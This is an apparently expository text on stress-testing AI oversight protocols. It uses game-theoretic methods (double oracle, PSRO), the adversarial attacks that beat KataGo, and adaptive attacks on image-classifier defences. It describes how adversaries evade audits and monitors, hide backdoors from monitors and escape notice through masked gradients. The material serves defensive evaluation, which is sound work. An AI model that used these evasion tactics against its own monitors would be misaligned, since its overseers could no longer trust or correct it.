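In fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. In two-player zero-sum games, these averages approach a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the three-channel game starts with the overseer auditing A and the adversary attacking A. By the fifth round, the overseer has audited A three times and B twice. A protocol with those frequencies has a worst-case loss of 4, close to the game value. But in the sixth round the overseer audits B again, and the worst-case loss of the average rises to 5. Nobody knows in general how fast the averages converge, which Zhang and Sandholm describe as one of the oldest open problems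 in game theory.

Double oracle, which H. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced in 2003, is a four-step loop that calculates how much weight to give each earlier strategy.

1. Write down the expected loss for every pairing of the strategies found so far. This table is the restricted game.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game, which gives each player a mixed strategy.
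3. Search the full game for each player's best response to the other's mixed strategy.
4. Add these best responses to the restricted game, or stop if neither player can do better than its current mixed strategy.

If the game is finite and the best responses are exact, the algorithm always ends at a Nash equilibrium of the full game. Each round adds at least one new strategy, so in the worst case the restricted game grows until it contains every strategy in the full game.

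*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) adapted this scheme to games too large for exact calculation. Its method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), trains approximate best responses and estimates the table by simulation. It also replaces the second step with a meta-strategy solver, which can be any rule for choosing the mixture of opponents to train against next. A solver that always picks the latest opponent leads back to the rock-paper-scissors cycle. One that weights all earlier opponents equally gives fictitious play, and one that finds a Nash equilibrium gives double oracle.

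In an oversight test, the overseer's strategies might be complete protocols, each with its own monitor, audit rates and rules for suspension, and the adversary's might be trained attack models. With 20 of each, the table of pairings has 400 entries. Adding one protocol and one attacker means estimating 41 more entries, each of which takes many runs.

PSRO belongs to an approach called empirical game-theoretic analysis, which Michael Wellman developed for situations that researchers can simulate but can't describe mathematically. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2022) lists auctions, security games and social dilemmas among the approach's uses. AI oversight is a natural candidate because researchers can only find out how a language model fares against a monitor by running the two together.

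Errors in the simulated table carry over into the protocol. Suppose the restricted game contains channels A and B, and the tester underestimates the damage from an unaudited attack on A as 8 instead of 10. The solver would set the audit rate for A at 57 percent instead of 62.5 percent, and the true loss from attacking A would be 4.29, compared with 3.75 with the correct estimate. Konicki and colleagues reduce such errors by recording what happens during each simulation as well as the final score. For example, if two protocols use the same monitor but respond differently to its alarms, the tester can pool data from both to estimate how often the monitor raises an alarm. They prove that, with high probability, this gives more accurate payoff estimates than averaging final scores from the same simulations.

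### Double oracle on the three channels

The next table shows a complete run of double oracle, starting from "audit A" and "attack A". The restricted-game value is the loss when both players may use only the strategies found so far. The last two columns show how the mixed strategies from the restricted game perform in the full game.

| Round | Overseer's audits (A, B, C) | Adversary's attacks (A, B, C) | Restricted-game value | Worst-case loss | NashConv |
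|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5/8, 3/8, 0 | 3/8, 5/8, 0 | 3.75 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 19/31, 11/31, 1/31 | 6/31, 10/31, 15/31 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 0 |

In round 1, the overseer blocks the only known attack. The adversary's best response is to attack B, so it adds that attack to the restricted game. The overseer is already playing its best response, so it adds nothing.

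In round 2, the adversary attacks B, and the overseer cannot stop it because the restricted game contains only audits of A. The overseer's best response in the full game is to audit B, so it adds that audit to the restricted game.

In round 3, both players can use A and B, and the solver makes the two attacks equally good. The overseer never audits C, however, so the adversary adds an attack there, which would do 4 units of damage, slightly more than the 3.75 from attacking either A or B.

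In round 4, the adversary always attacks C. The overseer can't audit C yet, so the best it can do is keep the loss from A and B at or below 4. Auditing A with any probability between 3/5 and 2/3 achieves this, and the table uses 2/3. The overseer then adds audits of C, which completes the game, and round 5 gives the equilibrium.

NashConv rises from 0.25 to 4 in the fourth round, even though the overseer's worst-case loss stays at 4. The whole increase comes from the adversary, whose strategy has become completely predictable. An overseer who knew that strategy could audit C every time and lose nothing. A tester who saved the round-4 adversary to use against other protocols would have a script with a single attack that isn't very damaging.

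The overseer's protocol can get worse too. In the earlier example with two review procedures and four attacks, suppose the restricted game starts with both procedures but only attacks a and b. Adding attack c raises the protocol's worst-case loss to 6.73. Adding attack d then lowers it to 4.67, the lowest possible. A company that ran out of time after the second round would have a worse protocol than it started with, even though it had fixed a real weakness.

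### Anytime PSRO

McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, construct a game with nine strategies per player in which double oracle's NashConv rises in every round except the last. They instead give each player a separate restricted game, in which the player can use only the strategies it has found so far but its opponent can use any strategy in the full game. Solving this game gives the player the least exploitable mixture of the strategies it has. Old mixtures remain available when a strategy is added, so the player's worst-case loss can't rise from one round to the next.

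On the three-channel game, the exact version of this method gives NashConv values of 6, 2.25, 0.25, 0.13 and 0. In the example with two review procedures, the overseer already has both procedures, so from the start it would choose the protocol with a loss of 4.67.

McAleer and colleagues warn that the method can get stuck if it doesn't choose a new best response when several are equally good. This could happen in the fourth round of the three-channel example, where the adversary has reached its equilibrium mixture and all three audits are equally good replies. If the overseer chose to audit A or B again, the run would stop before the overseer had tried auditing C.

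In a large game, nobody can list all the opponent's strategies. Anytime PSRO therefore trains one opponent continuously while adjusting the player's mixture of strategies against it. This approximation no longer guarantees that exploitability won't rise, but it rarely rose in the experiments. In a game where both players climb hills on a continuous surface, ordinary PSRO took about five million episodes to become less exploitable than its random starting point. Anytime PSRO was less exploitable than ordinary PSRO throughout.

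A user of ordinary PSRO can get some of the same benefit at the end of a run. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an observation by Yongzhao Wang and others that the best available mixture never gets worse, whichever solver is used, because strategies are added and never removed. The company with two review procedures could therefore have kept both and searched for their least exploitable mixture before deploying either. That search, like any estimate of the worst case, needs a strong attacker.

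### Overfitting to the opponents in training

Two players who learn together can become dependent on each other's habits. Lanctot and colleagues measured this in a game of laser tag, in which players move around a small map and score points by hitting each other with a beam. They trained several pairs in the same way except for the random seed, then matched players from different pairs. On the simplest map, two players' combined score averaged 30.44 when they had trained together and 20.03 when they had not, a drop of 34.2 percent. The table shows this drop, which the researchers call joint-policy correlation, for all three maps.

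| Laser tag map | Separate learners | Parallel version of PSRO |
|---|---|---|
| small2 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| small3 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| small4 | 71.7% | 15.0% |

PSRO greatly reduced players' reliance on familiar partners by training them against a mixture of opponents. The measure of this reliance uses the players' combined scores, so it doesn't show how badly a hostile opponent could beat them. The reliance was almost absent in two other games, where the players had less need to react to each other.

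A similar check would be easy to run on oversight protocols. A tester could train five overseer and adversary pairs with different seeds, then run each overseer against the four adversaries it did not train with. If its loss is much higher against them than against its training partner, the overseer has probably learned to counter that partner's attacks instead of learning a general defence.

PSRO can still overfit to the restricted game's equilibrium, since training against a few selected opponents gives no practice against the rest. Lanctot and colleagues therefore made the solver give every earlier strategy a minimum probability. Among the settings they tried in Leduc poker, spreading 40 percent of the probability evenly over all strategies gave the lowest NashConv, while 10 percent worked best for winning against fixed opponents. An overseer trained this way would keep practicing against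 old attacks after the adversary had stopped using them.

Some situations may also never come up in training, such as an alarm when the adversary always avoids them, so the overseer gets no practice at handling them. *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) uses a stricter solver that finds subgame perfect equilibria, in which each player's plan must remain a best response even in parts of the game that normal play wouldn't reach. PSRO converged faster with this solver than with one that finds ordinary Nash equilibria, although the games studied, including one about bargaining, were not zero-sum.

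Even an exact best response may add little to a player's set of strategies. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2021) gives a rock-paper-scissors example in which one player's current mixture contains only rock and paper. The other player's best response is paper, but that player already has strategies that do well against this mixture. Adding rock would be more useful, because the player's options would then include the equilibrium of the full game.

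Researchers have tried to avoid such wasted rounds by rewarding new strategies for being different. Bighashdel and colleagues divide these rewards into two kinds. Behavioural diversity rewards a strategy for acting differently, and response diversity rewards it for getting different results against the existing opponents. Response diversity is probably more useful for finding attacks, because renaming the variables in a backdoor changes the adversary's behaviour, but the same monitors may well catch the backdoor.

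AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached Grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, used specialised opponents for a similar purpose. Its training league included exploiter agents alongside the main agents that DeepMind wanted to improve. Some exploiters trained only against the current main agents, while others looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. An exploiter didn't have to play well against everyone, because a main agent could learn from any single strategy that beat it. DeepMind also reset exploiters periodically so that they would look for new weaknesses.

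### Slow convergence and the stopping rule

Zhang and Sandholm note that double oracle often finds strong strategies within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in enormous games, but they prove that it can take exponentially many. In their main example, two players each choose a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose the highest number.

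Each player writes a number in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing the other's digits. If both start with 0, the best response is 1, which wins 2 points. The best response to 1 is 2, and so on up to the highest number. With 20 digits there are just over a million numbers, so double oracle needs about a million rounds to solve a game with only 20 decisions per player. NashConv stays at 4 until the last round and then drops to 0, so the tester would see no sign of progress before then.

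An arms race in oversight could look similar. If a monitor can unpack three layers of disguised code, the adversary's easiest reply may be to add a fourth, and the developers then extend the monitor to four. Each reply is the best available at the time, but both sides would improve more by preparing for many layers at once.

This result holds however the algorithm breaks ties, whereas Zhang and Sandholm's strongest bounds for games in which both players see everything assume that ties go the least helpful way. The algorithm can also reach an approximate equilibrium much sooner than an exact one. In another example, one player has to guess the other's string of 20 binary digits, and a win is worth 1 and a defeat −1. An exact equilibrium requires all of the roughly one million possible strings, but after about 200 rounds neither player can gain more than 0.02 by changing strategy.

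A better solver can't remove the difficulty if it uses only information from the restricted game. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any such solver and any number of strategies, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In some of these games, a solver with information about the full game could finish in a few rounds.

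Their own method, Global PSRO, is designed to obtain some of that information. It trains several candidate strategies in each round, estimates how exploitable the best mixture would be after adding each one, and keeps the candidate that gives the lowest estimate. It also keeps the strongest opponent found while making that estimate. In the three-channel game, an overseer who can only audit A has a worst-case loss of 6. Adding audits of B would reduce that loss to 4, but adding audits of C would leave it at 6, so the method would choose B.

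Zhang and colleagues tested Global PSRO on several small games and on 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game. The Goofspiel results below show the estimated exploitability of the best mixture each method could form at three points in training.

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million steps | 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| PSRO with a Nash solver | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
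| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| Best final result with a diversity term | 0.554 | 0.281 | 0.149 |
| Best final result with one shared network | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |

Anytime PSRO did better than ordinary PSRO here at first but ended at the same level. Rewarding diversity helped less than estimating what each new strategy would contribute. The figures are averages over only four runs, and they rely on trained opponents because an exact calculation would have taken too long. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game, ordinary PSRO was slightly better than the new method.

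Few large games can run to completion, so users need another stopping rule. Bighashdel and colleagues mention two common ones, stopping after a fixed number of rounds and stopping once the estimated gain from switching strategies falls below a threshold. Meeting either condition does not show that the players have reached an equilibrium. If the adversary's search had missed attack C in the third round of the three-channel run, both players would have appeared to have no better option. The tester would have reported a loss of 3.75 and a NashConv of 0, although the true worst-case loss was 4. If the search had failed in the first round, the run would have ended with a protocol that always audits A and has an apparent loss of 0 but a true worst-case loss of 6.

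In 2019, Frans Oliehoek and colleagues proposed calling such a result a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player found an improvement with the resources available. The term is only useful alongside a description of those resources, because an hour of random search and a month of training by several methods could both produce such an equilibrium.

### PSRO against ordinary self-play

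PSRO's added complexity would be easier to justify if it clearly produced better players than simpler methods. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five games that are fairly large but small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. One was a version of Liar's Dice, and the others were versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves.

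The study compared PSRO with a fictitious-play method, a method based on counterfactual regret minimisation and several policy-gradient methods. A policy-gradient method adjusts a player directly, making actions more likely if they led to good results. In self-play, both sides learn this way at the same time, without a restricted game or a stored population. The simplest versions can cycle, but the three standard methods in the study, PPO, PPG and MMD, also encourage some randomness and limit the size of each change.

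The researchers tried 50 settings for each of the seven algorithms in each game, with three random seeds per setting. They then reran the five best settings with ten new seeds, for a total of 7,000 training runs. The three standard policy-gradient methods did best overall and were about equally good. PSRO was largely uncompetitive. It did badly in three of the games, and in one version of Hex it found an equilibrium with only some seeds. The fictitious-play method matched the policy-gradient methods in a few cases but usually did worse.

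Rudolph and colleagues consider the question open. Four of their five games are quite similar, and they tested only the original version of PSRO, which has dozens of variants. Every run ended after 10 million steps, although early experiments suggested that all the methods would have kept improving. PSRO might also have done better with different settings. Because the researchers expected PSRO to do worse, they published full details of their tuning so that others could check whether it was fair.

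They couldn't have included variants such as Global PSRO, whose results suggest that the original version leaves a lot of room for improvement. But Zhang and colleagues compared Global PSRO only with other kinds of PSRO. Policy-gradient methods have improved as well. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) reduce the random noise in each update by averaging over the actions a player might take next. In medium-sized games, this lowered exact exploitability by more than 15 percent compared with carefully tuned alternatives, which were all policy-gradient methods too. Comparing the new versions directly would be more informative than either study alone.

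Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with a fictitious-play method on Leduc poker. PSRO won more against a set of fixed opponents but ended up more exploitable. They suggest that PSRO was better at exploiting weak players because it trains to find flaws. PSRO also commits to one complete strategy at the start of each game, while the fictitious-play method learns how to randomise at every decision. This difference may matter for an overseer, who might need to vary individual audit decisions during the day instead of picking one plan each morning.

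### Building a protocol and testing it

These comparisons measure how well each method builds strong players. A tester with a finished protocol needs only one strong attack against it, and any valid attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. PSRO's poor results against self-play are therefore no reason to distrust an attack found by PSRO.

PSRO is more useful to a tester when the protocol will go through several versions. The restricted game's table records how every version does against every attack found so far, so the tester can see at once if a change has reopened an old weakness. In the example at the start, the revised protocol that always audits B would score a perfect 0 against the latest attack but a 10 against the attack on A. The stored attacks also give new searches varied starting points.

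The table doesn't measure how the final protocol would do against attacks outside it, and the developers have already tuned the protocol against every attack in it. Smith and colleagues make the same point about comparing PSRO runs. A player's apparent gain from switching strategies depends on which alternatives the tester considers, so a run that found few good strategies can look more stable than it is. They added a fixed set of strategies from separate runs to every comparison. McAleer and colleagues went further in their larger games and trained new opponents from scratch against saved copies of each solution.

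A tester of an oversight protocol can hold back some attacks during development and also train a new attacker once the protocol is final. The new attacker should have at least as much time and computing power as the attackers used in development. Otherwise it may fail only because it is weaker than they were. One Go program went through nine rounds of alternating training and still lost most of its games to an attacker trained afterwards.

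## Repeated attack and defence in the game of Go

That program was a version of KataGo, a free program that was then the strongest publicly available Go player. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers found a way to beat KataGo, its developers trained it to resist the attack, and researchers trained new adversaries to beat the new versions. The results are probably the fullest published record of how one system did against both old attacks and attacks made specifically for it.

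In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then looks further ahead. Researchers measure the size of the search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. A network from December 2023 needs about 64 visits to play better than any human on record.

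### An attack on a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no direct access to its weights. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained player would lose almost every game, so training began against an early version of KataGo with no search. They made the opponent stronger each time the adversary won often enough.

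The first successful adversary exploited the way computer Go counts dead stones, as the attack by Timbers and colleagues had. It led KataGo to pass too early, then passed too, ending the game while ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

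Repeating the training against the patched version produced a different attack, known as the cyclic attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72 percent of 50 games.

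The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but one of the researchers, an expert player, learned its attack from its game records. Without a computer's help, this player used the attack to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server and to beat KataGo at 100,000 visits.

### Training on known attack positions

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

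*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more attack positions. The table includes the earlier results for comparison. Its last column gives the adversary's total training compute as a share of KataGo's.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
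| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Same as above | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Same as above | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The "gift" adversary exploits a different weakness by getting KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stops KataGo from recapturing. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

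In February 2024, the developers added positions from the two adversaries that had beaten the December network to KataGo's training data. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had dropped from 65 to 3 percent at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's had dropped from 91 percent to 0 at 512 visits. A retrained adversary then won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits. A tester with only the two older attacks would have concluded that the defence worked. If the overseer's loss is the share of games KataGo loses, the evaluation gap for the older cyclic attack is at least 72 percentage points.

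Tseng and colleagues summarise this defence with a higher figure, reporting that further training raised the original adversary's win rate from 0 to 92 percent with 8 percent as much compute as the defence used. They don't give a visit count for the 92 percent, so the results at 4,096 and 65,536 visits are easier to interpret. The compute comparison could also mislead, because it counts all of KataGo's training, most of which had nothing to do with defending against attacks. The last retraining used 293 days of compute on a V100, an older data-centre graphics processor, and started from an adversary that had already used 3,378 days.

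### Nine rounds of alternating training

The researchers then tried to anticipate new attacks by training KataGo and the adversary in turn, starting from the undefended KataGo and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the new version of KataGo.

After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all eight adversaries it had trained against since the original. In training, each version had quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against its latest opponent at 256 visits. The researchers tested the final version against the ninth adversary, which it had never trained against, and against two others trained separately. They named these two "atari", a Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, and "stall", because it begins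 by passing.

| Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Stall | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Stall | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

The defence failed most strikingly against the atari adversary, which had no access to the intermediate versions and used slightly less than 5 percent of the final version's compute. But the defence made attacks harder at high visit counts. With 4,096 visits, KataGo beat both separately trained adversaries about 95 percent of the time. If the researchers had tested only those two at that setting, they could have concluded that KataGo was nearly safe, which the ninth adversary showed to be false.

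Defending against a known attack took much less compute than finding one. The nine rounds of defence used 282 processor-days in total, while the nine rounds of attack used 5,114, about 18 times as many. But a defender who wants to prepare for the next attack must first spend the compute to find it. The defence also made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo beat the final version in 66 percent of games.

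### A different kind of network

KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. KataGo's creator, David Wu, had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. At 65,536 visits the program was probably stronger than any human, but a retrained cyclic adversary won 78 percent of games against it. Even without retraining, the original adversary won 2.5 percent of games against the program at 512 visits.

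This is good evidence that convolution isn't the sole cause, but it doesn't show that attacking the transformer took little compute. The retraining alone took 409 processor-days, and the adversary's total training used 4.7 times as much compute as the transformer's, mainly because the transformer had trained for only 563 processor-days.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues had more success with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. They tested this network and a purely convolutional one against the original cyclic adversary, starting from 24 openings in which a ring had already formed. The adversary won 70 percent of games against the convolutional network and 24 percent against the mixed one. However, they didn't retrain the adversary against the mixed network. KataGo's first defence had done even better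 against the same adversary, but a retrained version still defeated it.

### Stalled adversaries

In the nine-round experiment, the ninth adversary beat the fifth, sixth and eighth versions of KataGo, even at 4,096 visits. Those versions had looked robust because the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did badly against KataGo at 16 visits or more. Tseng and colleagues think that these earlier adversaries had probably got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked.

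Too little training may explain some of this. The sixth and eighth adversaries each trained for about 300 processor-days, compared with 1,005 for the ninth, but the fifth trained for 862. Progress was also hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary improved little for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked against deep searches. Anyone who had stopped its training earlier could have wrongly concluded that the defence was strong.

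The adversary's starting point also seems to matter. When the researchers started an adversary from a copy of KataGo, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, and they gave up. Starting from a copy of the target seemed promising in Liar's Poker, but in Go this may have kept the adversary close to ordinary good play, where KataGo is strongest.

Without further training, evaluators can test every adversary against every version of the defence and record the results in a table, as PSRO does. If a later adversary beats an earlier version that had seemed robust, the first test of that version was too weak.

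Similar problems occur outside Go. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for trained agents against 432 adversaries, each with different training settings. Settings that worked well against one defence often failed against others. A tester who tunes an adversary against one oversight protocol and reuses the settings for a second may therefore overestimate the second protocol's safety.

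### Many attacks on one weakness

All nine adversaries in the series used cyclic attacks, as did the atari and stall adversaries and the one that beat the transformer. They differed in details that make little difference to a human, such as the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. The usual defence is to capture the inner group first, though against the atari adversary a human can instead capture one of the many stones it leaves exposed. KataGo, however, had to learn many of the variants separately.

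In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that a rule of thumb for judging whether a group can survive works for ordinary shapes but fails for groups that loop back on themselves. Such groups are rare in self-play, and their size, shape and surrounding stones vary too much for added examples to cover every combination.

The number of attacks a defence has beaten is a poor measure of how many weaknesses it has fixed. If a company trains its monitor on twenty ways to hide the same backdoor, the monitor may still miss another. The tester should therefore include variants of known attacks among those it holds back, to check whether the monitor has learned the general idea. The tester should also search for different kinds of attack, since an adversary that has found one winning method has little reason to look for another. Restarting the adversary from an early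 checkpoint helps only sometimes. The gift and atari adversaries both began from the same checkpoint, which hadn't yet learned the cyclic attack, but the atari adversary found a cyclic attack anyway.

### Three definitions of robustness

No Go program plays perfectly, so in principle some opponent can beat any of them. Tseng and colleagues propose three ways to judge whether a program's weaknesses matter.

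A system has human robustness if it doesn't make serious mistakes that an ordinarily skilled person would avoid. In a hypothetical test, an observer who knows where the system will go wrong hands those decisions to a person who doesn't know what will happen next. If the person would consistently and intentionally do much better, the system isn't human-robust. None of the defended Go programs passes, since an amateur could avoid the losing moves almost every time. A company could apply a similar test to its monitor by giving engineers the sabotage that the monitor missed, mixed with honest work, and seeing how much of the sabotage they catch.

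Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins at a chosen rate, without using more compute per move than the target. For a target $\pi$ and a permitted failure rate $p$ for the adversary, it is

$$R_p(\pi)=\min\{\text{training compute of } a:\ \Pr(a\text{ beats }\pi)\ge 1-p\}.$$

An experiment can give only an upper bound on $R_p$, because someone might find an attack that needs less compute. With $p=0.5$, the atari adversary gives a bound of 5 percent of KataGo's training compute for the final version at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, the lowest bound is 26 percent, from the ninth adversary. The measure is meaningful only if the attacker can't copy the target's weights, since a copy would win half its games with no training.

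Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly a system's results against an adversary improve as it uses more compute on each decision. In Go, the researchers compared this rate with how quickly KataGo improves against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. Extra search helped a lot against the gift and atari adversaries, but none of the defended programs improved as quickly against the strongest adversaries as against their own copies. An overseer could measure the same thing by giving a monitor more time per submission. If the monitor's detection rate against the best known attack barely rises, more review time won't fix the weakness.

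### Query access and scoring rules

These attacks needed extensive access to KataGo's network, which a real attacker may not have. Without it, the original adversary did far worse, winning only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. Human players later used the cyclic attack successfully against both. Access was much more important for discovering the weakness than for using it afterwards. Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited it before, although KataGo had been widely used since 2019.

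If a company keeps its monitor private but builds it from a public model, an adversary may still find the public model useful to practise against. However, the frozen KataGo couldn't respond to repeated losses, while a real overseer might notice an attack and change the protocol. Tseng and colleagues suggest studying defences that update while the adversary is still learning.

The objection about scoring rules is fair for the first adversary, whose wins depended on a technicality, but not for the cyclic attack, which captures stones in the normal way. Still, smaller problems of this kind kept appearing. During training, the gift adversary learned to drag games out to the move limit, where the program scored the unfinished board. This happened in 59 percent of games until the researchers began counting such games as losses and then increased the penalty. The stall adversary's opening passes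 work for Black only because a setting stops KataGo from passing in reply and winning at once.

### Newer KataGo networks

After these experiments, the KataGo project introduced a larger series of networks in May 2024, which Tseng and colleagues didn't test, and added two more strong networks in March and April 2026. The project rates its networks by playing them against each other, so a weakness they all share could easily go undetected.

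KataGo has also moved to transformers. Its May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), describe transformer training support as experimental. In a later notice, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the Go analysis service AI Sensei announces that it has switched to KataGo's strongest transformer network and reports fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The notice gives no results against adversaries.

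Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved and expects rare failures to remain. Nobody appears to have published results from an adversary trained against the 2026 networks, so it is unclear how much harder those networks are to beat.

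## Fixed and adaptive attacks on machine-learning defences

The Go experiments tested one program against many attacks. Research on machine-learning defences covers dozens of systems, many of them tested twice, first by their developers with a fixed attack and later by other researchers with an attack designed for that defence. The oldest of these comparisons used image classifiers, which assign a picture to a class such as "cat" or "truck".

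### Hidden gradients in image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. For an image $x$ of class $y$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ with

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon,$$

where $f$ gives the classifier's answer and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. A common limit lets each pixel's brightness move by 8 steps out of 255, which a person would hardly notice. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still gets right under attack. A weak attack makes this figure too high.

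Most attacks follow the gradient. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the classifier's confidence in the right answer, changes the pixels slightly to lower that confidence, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Suppose the confidence in "cat" falls steadily from 1 to 0 as a change to the image grows from 0 to 10, and the classifier switches to "dog" once the confidence drops below 0.5. An attack that follows the slope succeeds once the change passes 5. Now suppose the developer rounds the confidence to the nearest whole number. It stays at 1 until the change reaches 5 and then drops to 0. The slope at the start is zero, so the attack never changes the image. The defence looks perfect in the test, but a change slightly larger than 5 still fools the classifier.

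This is called gradient masking, and developers can cause it without meaning to. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes several causes besides operations like rounding. A defence that adds randomness makes any single measurement of the slope unreliable, and in a very long chain of calculations the slope can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large.

The paper also lists signs that an attack is failing for this reason. The attack may succeed less often when larger changes are allowed, or still fail sometimes when there is no limit on the change. An attacker with full access to the model may do worse than one without it. Random guessing may find adversarial examples that a gradient search missed. A tester of oversight protocols can use similar checks. For example, if an adversary that knows the audit rates does less damage than one that doesn't, the tester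 needs a better adversary.

Several audits found that published defences failed against attacks tailored to them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, broke all ten of the methods they tested for detecting adversarial examples, which came from seven recent papers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and its attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2020 audit by Florian Tramèr and others broke thirteen defences, and counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

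The two ICLR defences that didn't mask gradients both trained the classifier on adversarial examples. The stronger one, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, chooses the classifier's weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the classifier's loss on one image. The inner maximum is the adversary's best response, which the training approximates afresh for each image as the classifier changes. The classifier kept 47 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The other defence trained partly on adversarial examples made for an earlier model and kept only 15 percent, although the test allowed changes only half as large. Even Madry's method gives limited protection against kinds of change that it did not train on.

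### AutoAttack and RobustBench

These audits took expert work on each defence, and their results were hard to compare. AutoAttack was an attempt to make strong tests routine. It runs a fixed sequence of four attacks and has no settings for the tester to get wrong. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, relies on it.

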